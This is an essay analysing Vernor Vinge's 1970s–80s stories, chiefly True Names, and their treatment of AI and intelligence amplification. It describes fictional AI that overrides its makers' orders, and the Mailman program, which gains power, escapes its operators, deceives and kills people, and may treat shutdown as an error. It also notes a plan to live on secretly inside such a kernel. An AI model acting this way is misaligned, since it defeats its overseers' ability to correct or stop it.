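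Engineering does come in at the end, at least in the 1987 text. Tatja leaves with Profirio and promises Svir that she will return with genetic improvements. The two of them will then guide the planet's people toward membership of a galactic civilization, in secret and so without giving them a say. This resembles the "domestication" of the human race that Pederson had worried about.

### "Long Shot"

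Ilse, the main character of "Long Shot" (*Analog*, August 1972), is the AI of a ship that people launch toward Alpha Centauri because the sun is about to flare up and kill them. Her brain is iron and germanium doped with arsenic. Steve (2019), in *SF Stories I'm Reading*, isn't entirely sure that "AI" is the word for her, but the system has no living brain. Robotics Through Science Fiction's *Chapter 3* (2019) contains the full text and a headnote about "our slide into the Singularity" under the date 1972. The headnote must be later, since Vinge dated his first use of the term to 1982. The story itself doesn't mention the Singularity.

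Signal delay made Norman break down when he got too far from his computer, and it is also why Ilse needs her whole mind on board. As she swings around the sun, Earth orders her to fire her engines thirteen seconds too early. She has four seconds to decide, and checking with Earth would take at least sixteen minutes because a signal needs about eight minutes each way. She overrides the order and fires at the time she has calculated herself. Vinge writes that "independence was the essence of Ilse's nature", and no one in this story worries, as Pederson did, about a machine that overrules its makers. Her makers acknowledge the error offhandedly because they don't believe she can appreciate an apology.

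Less than two years out, the sun grows ten times brighter over three weeks, and Earth goes silent. Ilse puzzles over this for months. For the long cruise she splits her mind into three equal parts, two of which must agree on any important decision. The parts check one another constantly, but they don't regularly check her library of stored programs, because her designers wrongly thought checking would do more harm than time would. The programs' magnetic patterns fade over the centuries, starting with the least used, and some time after her midcourse correction Ilse discovers that she has forgotten what her mission is for.

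The last programs Ilse can still find are for surveying a planet's biochemistry and entering its atmosphere, so she guesses that she has something crucial to do after landing. To save what is left, she copies every program into her own memory and back again every seventy years. Copying can introduce errors, so each of her three minds does it separately, and she tests the navigation programs by solving problems with them. She also studies her own body. Much of it is filled with a substance that she has to keep close to absolute zero, with several wires running into it. She warms the substance by a few thousandths of a degree, compares the result with her chemistry programs, and concludes that it is ice with various impurities, though she can't see what use it is.

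She can still look for a planet. A thousand years from her destination she starts watching its two main stars, which she calls Able and Baker, for five years each in turn. After fifteen rounds she is certain of one planet, and she later finds several more. Her rocket has also deteriorated, so when she reaches Able II she has ten seconds to choose between landing there for good and flying on to Baker II, thirteen months away, with no chance of turning back. She decides in three seconds. Able II has oxygen and complex carbon compounds, looks blue-green, and meets every criterion she can remember, whereas Baker II seems a bit too yellow and dry.

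On the ground she goes through her memories again and tests every part of herself, but learns nothing. The only thing she hasn't tried is the ice, so she lets it warm up. A small piece of metal expands and closes a circuit to a backup memory that her designers had left cold and switched off. Following its instructions, she heats a tank of amniotic fluid to 37 degrees Celsius and puts a single microorganism into it, expecting to know more in nine months.

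Readers see at once that the microorganism is a human zygote, but Ilse doesn't, and she never deduces her purpose. She reasons her way to a suitable planet and to one thing left to try, and then people who died ten thousand years earlier supply the answer. Her designers made the thought of leaving the mission unfinished the only thing that can frighten her, so she stays determined to reach her goal even when she forgets what it is.

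In "Grimm's Story", Tatja knows more about her plan than Svir and the reader do. Here Vinge does the opposite and lets the reader understand more than Ilse. She calculates much faster than we can, but we know what happened to the sun and can guess what is in the ice. The narrator calls "senile decay" the chief danger of the voyage. Vinge later listed senility as one of the ways around Campbell's objection and illustrated it with a television comedy, though this story would also have been a fairly good example.

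Robin Murphy, the roboticist behind Robotics Through Science Fiction, uses "Long Shot" to teach planning and gives it an A+ for realism. She starts with the difference between closed and open worlds. A factory robot works in a closed world, which engineers have arranged to prevent surprises. It has no way of representing a worker, so it may hit one who steps into its path. Ilse has to cope with an open world because her designers couldn't list every possible fault in advance. In the story, they include a backup memory for the same reason, knowing there will be dangers they haven't imagined.

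Murphy then divides planning into generating a plan, selecting the resources for it, implementing it, and monitoring how it goes. Ilse generates a plan when she computes a trajectory, selects resources when she picks a program from her library on incomplete information, and implements the plan when she fires the rocket. She is monitoring when she notices that the rocket delivers only three quarters of its rated thrust. Murphy says that robotics often neglects monitoring. It mattered on NASA's Deep Space One probe, launched in 1998, when a thruster valve stuck closed and the software compensated by switching to another way of controlling the craft.

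The lesson's comparison with means-ends analysis fits less well. The technique comes from the General Problem Solver, an early AI program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. If you can't plan all the way to the goal, you get as near to it as you can, then plan again from there. But you have to know the goal to tell whether you're getting nearer, and Ilse doesn't. She carries out the instructions she still has and hopes the rest will turn up, which works only because her designers hid a copy in the cargo.

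### "Original Sin"

The Shimans, the aliens of "Original Sin" (*Analog*, December 1972), are intelligent, but none has ever lived longer than twenty-five months. SFF Remembrance's *Original Sin* describes them as a cross between a kangaroo and a shark. In the two centuries since they met humans, or about a hundred of their lifetimes, they have gone from having no agriculture to roughly the technology of late twentieth-century America. Humans, who had nobody to copy, took about four hundred generations to get from the first farms to the same point.

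Human beings in the story have something close to immortality, and Earth's government doesn't want the Shimans to have it too. The Shimans are ravenous. They reproduce alone, and the young eat their way out of the parent and then eat most of each other. The government fears that if the Shimans had decades to learn and plan, they would spread into space and overrun everyone else. A longer life wouldn't make them think better, so this isn't quite IA. But it would ease the problem that nobody has time to learn enough, which Dunbar wanted to ease by wiring people to a library.

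The narrator, Professor Kekkonen, is a biologist secretly developing the treatment for Samuelson Enterprises. Tsumo, a police agent who has taken a bribe to protect him, turns out to agree with the government. Her husband went to the Shimans as a missionary and disappeared, and his converts may have eaten him. She tries to make Kekkonen give up the treatment, or at least build a flaw into it that would keep the Shimans from living long enough to develop space travel. Their Shiman escort, Sirbat, agrees with her that his species is evil. Some Shimans have become Christians and want to be good, but they still can't stop killing and eating each other.

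Even so, the story doesn't endorse the restriction. Tsumo fails to persuade Kekkonen, who reveals that Samuelson wants the Shimans to become competitors so that humanity will have to improve. SFF Remembrance finds it clear by the end which side Vinge supports. But Vinge makes that side hard to accept, because nothing in the story suggests that Earth is wrong about the danger.

The best argument for Kekkonen is fairness, since it is hard to justify denying a whole species the long life that your own enjoys. Samuelson's argument is much weaker, because competition improves only those who survive it and nobody could take the treatment back if it went badly. Pederson gave in because he believed an enemy would otherwise get there first, but Samuelson has no such excuse and is deliberately creating the rival.

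## True Names (1981): amplified hackers and a runaway program

Vinge wrote again about joining minds with computers in *True Names* (1981), this time with human minds. He wrote the novella between June 1979 and January 1980. According to SFcrowsnest's *True Names And The Opening Of The Cyberscience Frontier by Vernor Vinge*, it was the first story he wrote on a word processor. At 30,000 words, it filled half of a paperback, with George R. R. Martin's *Nightflyers* in the other half.

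The idea for *True Names* came from Vinge's chat with a stranger when both had logged in anonymously to the same computer. Each tried to work out who the other was. The historian Janet Abbate, in *True Risks?*, quotes Vinge's recollection that he ended the chat by giving up and telling the stranger that he was really a "personality simulator", and that his artificial nature would become obvious if he kept talking.

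### The Other Plane

*True Names* seems to be set in about the 2020s, since the Arpanet, which began in 1969, is more than half a century old. The best hackers call themselves warlocks and meet in the Other Plane, a shared imaginary country of swamps and castles that represents the world's computer networks. A row of stepping stones represents a route from one system to another, and a spell represents a program. To enter the Other Plane, a user sticks five electrodes to his scalp. The link carries about fifty thousand signals a second, less than a video channel and a tiny fraction of what Norman's implants carried. Vinge explains that this is enough because the user's imagination supplies the detail, much as a reader can picture a whole scene from a few dozen words.

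Warlocks hide their legal names, or True Names, because anyone who learns one can blackmail its owner. Roger Pollack, who writes interactive novels in Northern California, is the warlock Mr. Slippery and belongs to a group called the Coven. Government agents learn his True Name, and their leader, Virginia, threatens to revoke his license to use computers, which he would need for ninety-eight percent of jobs, unless he helps them identify the Mailman.

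The Mailman is a Coven member who communicates only through an old teleprinter in the castle hall and takes between an hour and a week to reply. Somebody has been quietly altering the programs that interpret federal law and allocate money, and the government thinks it is the Mailman. The government noticed the changes only because a few offices of the Federal Screw Standards Commission still kept their main records on paper. In the older departments, where investigators can check the programs directly, about thirty percent of them show tampering.

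Pollack's ally Erythrina, one of the ablest warlocks, mistakenly thinks the Mailman's delays come from distance. She believes he is an alien agent at least half an hour away by radio, probably in the asteroid belt. Signal delay had mattered in two of Vinge's earlier stories, so readers who knew them might well have believed her.

### How Pollack and Erythrina become superhuman

A careful warlock uses little bandwidth, which makes him hard to trace but limits him to roughly what one person can take in. Erythrina proposes that she and Pollack briefly grab a few hundred megahertz and search space-probe data for hidden transmissions. Pollack persuades the government to open its own systems to them.

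Pollack and Erythrina expect the search to take several hours. Soon after starting, Pollack notices processors that his new privileges would let him take over. He checks that he won't disrupt air traffic control or hospital life support, then takes computing power that several hundred people are using, and their terminals switch to other machines. Erythrina does much the same. In three minutes they search five years of transmissions and find nothing, so they decide to take over far more processors.

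Within seconds Pollack and Erythrina are the biggest users in North America, and they can't cope. Data arrives at thousands of times the normal rate, including ten million phone calls and all the continent's video. It hurts, and Pollack panics, thinking that his senses are burning out. He has been pouring the data straight into his own brain, and Erythrina tells him to "Use everything, not just the inputs!" The computers he controls can process the data first, as parts of the brain do with signals from the eyes and ears. The pain stops once he spreads his thinking across them, and this extra processing, rather than the data alone, makes him superhuman.

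Pollack can now follow every flight and every cashed check, and he can watch the lives of more than three hundred million people. He and Erythrina take over data centers in Europe and Asia within minutes, then break into the American military's networks. Pollack sorts through every piece of space junk within a million kilometers in a fraction of a second. Together they also go through fifty years of military and diplomatic messages, down to the requisitions for toilet paper. When Virginia's frightened superiors send helicopter gunships to his house, he changes the gunships' orders to attack an empty stretch of the Pacific.

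Vinge had evidently stopped worrying about the distance limit by the time he wrote True Names. Norman broke down fifteen miles from his computer, but Pollack's mind spans oceans with no ill effects, although even light would need about 67 milliseconds to reach the far side of the Earth.

Their search leads them to an enemy stronger than either of them, who looks like DON.MAC, the Mailman's first recruit. The fight uses nearly all the world's connected computing power. Nearly a billion people stare at blank screens, and aircraft circle over airports from London to Christchurch. Erythrina realizes that DON.MAC is a simulator, a program imitating a person, and DON.MAC cuts off the power and communications in her part of Providence, Rhode Island. To get her back, Pollack needs her address. She tells him her True Name, Debby Charteris, knowing he won't be able to keep it from the government. Together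 they take DON.MAC apart, while it sets off missiles in their silos across the Midwest.

Pollack and Erythrina now control every connected computer on and near Earth, and Erythrina says they could rule. She has already run a simulation, which shows that because some military units are still independent, they would have to destroy four to six major cities, possibly more, and then set up a secret police. She concludes that they would be worse than the existing government. Pollack arranges the terms of his surrender and shuts off his powers one by one, like a lobotomy patient who only vaguely knows what he has lost.

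The government lets the two hackers live, although DON.MAC had warned that it could never risk doing so. It spares them because it fears that something like the Mailman may come back, and it has no other experts who have held such power and given it up. It also forbids them to meet on the network, so that it can always use one against the other.

### Campbell's objection again

Because Pollack is the viewpoint character, Vinge had to show a superhuman mind from the inside, which Campbell had said nobody could do. He made this easier by starting with an ordinary clever man and keeping him superhuman for probably less than an hour. The reader follows Pollack as he becomes superhuman in stages, then returns to normal before the novelty wears off.

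Vinge conveys the change partly through quantities and partly by making familiar things small. Pollack's old self becomes "an insect wandering in the cathedral his mind had become". Vinge also likens the officials who want to kill Pollack to insects, and then to puppies that Pollack has to stop without hurting. Like the electrodes, Vinge gives a few cues and leaves the reader to imagine the rest.

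Vinge is much more cautious about what superhuman people think. They still talk like hackers, and Pollack says "let's pig it" when he agrees to seize computers all over the continent. Erythrina's smile is "deep with meanings she could never image before", but Vinge doesn't say what any of them are. Any reader can follow their reason for not ruling. Pollack has become enormously faster and can attend to thousands of things at once, which is mostly what Vinge later called weak superhumanity. Campbell's objection still applies to the harder kind.

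Vinge has another excuse for not explaining what Pollack understood during the experience, because Pollack can't explain it afterward. By then it is like "a fuzzy dream" to him, and he compares himself to a fish trying to imagine what a man in an airplane feels. The excuse doesn't cover the battle, which Vinge narrates as it happens.

Vinge shows Pollack's superhuman mind at work but leaves the story's cleverest thinking, which is Erythrina's, offstage. Deep in the military network, the two find hundreds of trillions of bytes of program that neither can understand, and they scramble it. Erythrina takes a few minutes longer than Pollack to return from her amplified state. He is briefly terrified that she means to rule alone, but then she follows him. In those minutes she has worked out what the program was and how she could use it.

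### What the Mailman was

Debby Charteris explains the Mailman's origin to Pollack about ten weeks after the battle. Some ten years earlier, a team at the National Security Agency had tried to automate the protection of computer systems. The team wrote a kernel, a small core program that would live inside larger systems and gradually gain power and awareness, whatever mistakes the operators made. Managers canceled the project because it was slow and expensive and, Charteris says, because they saw the resemblance to Frankenstein, or at least a threat to their own power. She guesses that somebody carelessly left a copy running in the system.

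The Mailman replied slowly because it thought slowly. Charteris says it needed hours of processing for seconds of self-awareness, and left anything urgent to ordinary programs. She puts its whole conscious life at fifteen or twenty hours, spread over several years. If it ran for three years, or about 26,000 hours, each hour of computing would have produced two or three seconds of thought, which agrees with her description.

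Some warlocks, known as werebots, liked to pose as humans who could turn into machines. The Coven took the Mailman for one of them, so anything mechanical about it looked like part of the act. This reverses Vinge's joke on the stranger, since here a program passes for a man who pretends to be a program.

The Mailman recruited people by offering them wealth and countries of their own. DON.MAC supposedly became the real ruler of Venezuela after a coup, which convinced another member, Wiley J. Bastard, who in ordinary life sold insurance in Peoria. The recruits helped hide their master by removing every page from the teleprinter. But Erythrina had watched DON.MAC for two thousand hours after the coup and never found a living person behind the image. She believed the Mailman drew its recruits in until it learned their True Names, then killed them, and that it had begun with the weakest.

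According to Charteris, the program was only protecting the system from everyone, including its owners, as its designers had built it to do. She suspects that it would eventually have used nuclear blackmail. It could have done so without ambition or hatred. The designers wanted a guardian that no operator's mistake could weaken, and such a program might treat an order to shut down as another mistake.

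The Mailman's growth is fairly believable because it is undramatic. As far as Charteris reports, it never redesigned itself to be cleverer, as a machine would in Good's intelligence explosion. It grew partly because its designers had built it to grow and partly because the networks it ran on became more powerful. Each change it made was small, and the government had handed so many decisions to programs that hardly anyone could check them.

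Vinge leaves a lot unexplained. The Mailman had been awake for less than a day in total, so it could hardly have planned all this unless its unconscious programs did most of the planning, in which case its self-awareness may not have mattered much. Vinge also doesn't make clear why protecting American computers required a coup in Venezuela, or how such a huge program went unnoticed in a military network. Everything we know about the Mailman's origin and purpose comes from Charteris, who is partly guessing and has her own reasons for wanting Pollack to believe it was a harmless idea gone wrong.

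### Erythrina's plan

Charteris is an old woman who started as a keypunch operator and later helped design the control programs for missile defenses. She has had one stroke and expects another. Her use of IA is the most modest in these stories and probably the most appealing. On the Other Plane she uses a program that backs up her last thirty seconds. When her attention wanders, it pulls her back and reloads her short-term memory. She says this usually gives her better concentration than she has ever had.

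Her larger plan is to do what the Mailman did. In the minutes when she lagged behind Pollack, she worked out how to make the kernel accept any personality. Each time she goes online, she transfers a little more of herself into it. The copy will carry on after her body dies, running as slowly as the Mailman did until she designs faster processors.

Pollack has come to Providence with a gun. Another Coven member, the Slimey Limey, has detected something like the Mailman on the network and thinks it has Erythrina's style. Pollack hid this from Virginia, because the government would have killed Charteris without a trial. Teenage security guards take the gun before he reaches Charteris's door. He tells himself that if she is a monster there is nothing he can do, and if she isn't, his survival will prove it. His survival wouldn't prove that, since a monster with no reason to fear him might not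 bother to kill him.

Charteris admits that she is everything he was afraid of, and says he could probably still stop her, presumably by telling the government. He has reasons to trust her. She gave him her True Name when doing so would mean losing her freedom, she came down when she could have ruled alone, and now she has confessed. But she hid the plan from him for weeks, and she admits that she lied earlier in the same conversation. While they talk, she is feeding the government's microphones a fake conversation of "tearful chitchat".

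Pollack doesn't go through any of this. He shakes his head, smiles, and thinks of the "slow-moving guardian angel" Ery will become. He decides that every race must reach a point where whether it is enslaved or becomes great depends on the goodwill of one or two people, and he is thankful that it was Ery and not the Mailman.

General Pederson was terrified that everything would depend on who went first. Pollack is less worried because he knows the person going first and expects that everyone will someday own the computing power that now takes a whole planet. He may be right about Charteris, but what outlives her will be Charteris combined with a kernel. The kernel's designers also wanted a guardian, and they built it to gain power and escape its operators' control. Neither Pollack nor Charteris asks whether that tendency will come with it.

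### Reception

*True Names* was a finalist for best novella in science fiction's two leading awards, the Hugo and the Nebula. Both went to Poul Anderson's "The Saturn Game", according to the Hugo Awards' *1982 Hugo Awards* page and SFWA's *1981 Nebula Awards* page. Anderson had the idea of a direct link between mind and computer before Vinge did. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says that *True Names* was the first story to firmly establish Vinge's reputation. It calls the plot "intermittently tangled" but the vision of cyberspace prescient. It also describes the Mailman as a "possibly paranormal (or demented) colleague", perhaps to avoid giving away the ending.

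The University of Houston's *Vernor Vinge Sees our Future* calls *True Names* a founding work of cyberpunk. Kelly (2010) says in *Singular Visionary* that many internet veterans credit the novella with shaping their ideas about how to govern the Net.

Marvin Minsky, the AI researcher who sat with Vinge on the 1982 panel, wrote an afterword for the November 1984 edition. He argued that people cope with things they don't understand by using symbols for what those things do. A driver turns a wheel without knowing how the steering works, and a warlock casts a spell without following the code. Minsky thought consciousness steers the brain in the same way, by choosing from something like a menu of symbols without access to the workings underneath.

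He expected programming to change in the same direction, with people stating what they wanted and intelligent programs writing the code, as AI models now do. He warned that we may be wrong about what we want, and that a servant that chooses its own methods may misinterpret our goals, as in W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw". He called goal-seeking programs that make themselves more and more powerful the "ultimate risk", because "the slightest accident of careless design" could lead them to put their goals ahead of ours.

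Minsky's example of a machine with "motives of its very own" is the Mailman, and a variant of his afterword, *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue* (1984), calls those motives ambitious. This is hard to reconcile with Charteris's account, in which the Mailman carried out its instructions by methods that nobody had intended. On that account, the Mailman better fits Minsky's warning about servants.

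Vinge also asks whether a copy of Erythrina would really be her, or only a new "person-thing" that resembles her. He answers that life inside a machine could be very much like ours, because our minds are already processes running in machines. But that doesn't settle the question, because the copy could have a life exactly like hers and Debby Charteris would still be dead. Vinge has her transfer herself gradually, perhaps to lessen this difficulty, but she is still in Providence while the copy grows.

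Abbate sees AI as both the novella's villain and its great hope, since Erythrina plans to survive by using the Mailman's own code. She also credits Vinge with avoiding the stereotypes of early cyberpunk by making an elderly woman both his most powerful hacker and his romantic lead. Tim May, a physicist who campaigned for strong encryption, found anarcho-capitalism in the story, but Abbate finds it closer to technocracy, because the heroes have little respect for private property and power belongs to whoever has the hardware and the skill. Pollack's hope that everyone will someday have such power suggests that Vinge saw the technocracy as temporary.

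In about 2009, she thought the only technical element nowhere near being achieved was self-aware programs that had their own desires and could act spontaneously. Programs that act on their own have since become common, but whether any are self-aware is still disputed.

Reason's *Inside Vernor Vinge's FBI File* (2025) describes the novella as hackers fighting "a corrupt, incompetent government". This fits the beginning, but Pollack and Erythrina later spend months repairing that government's computers, after deciding that they would govern worse.
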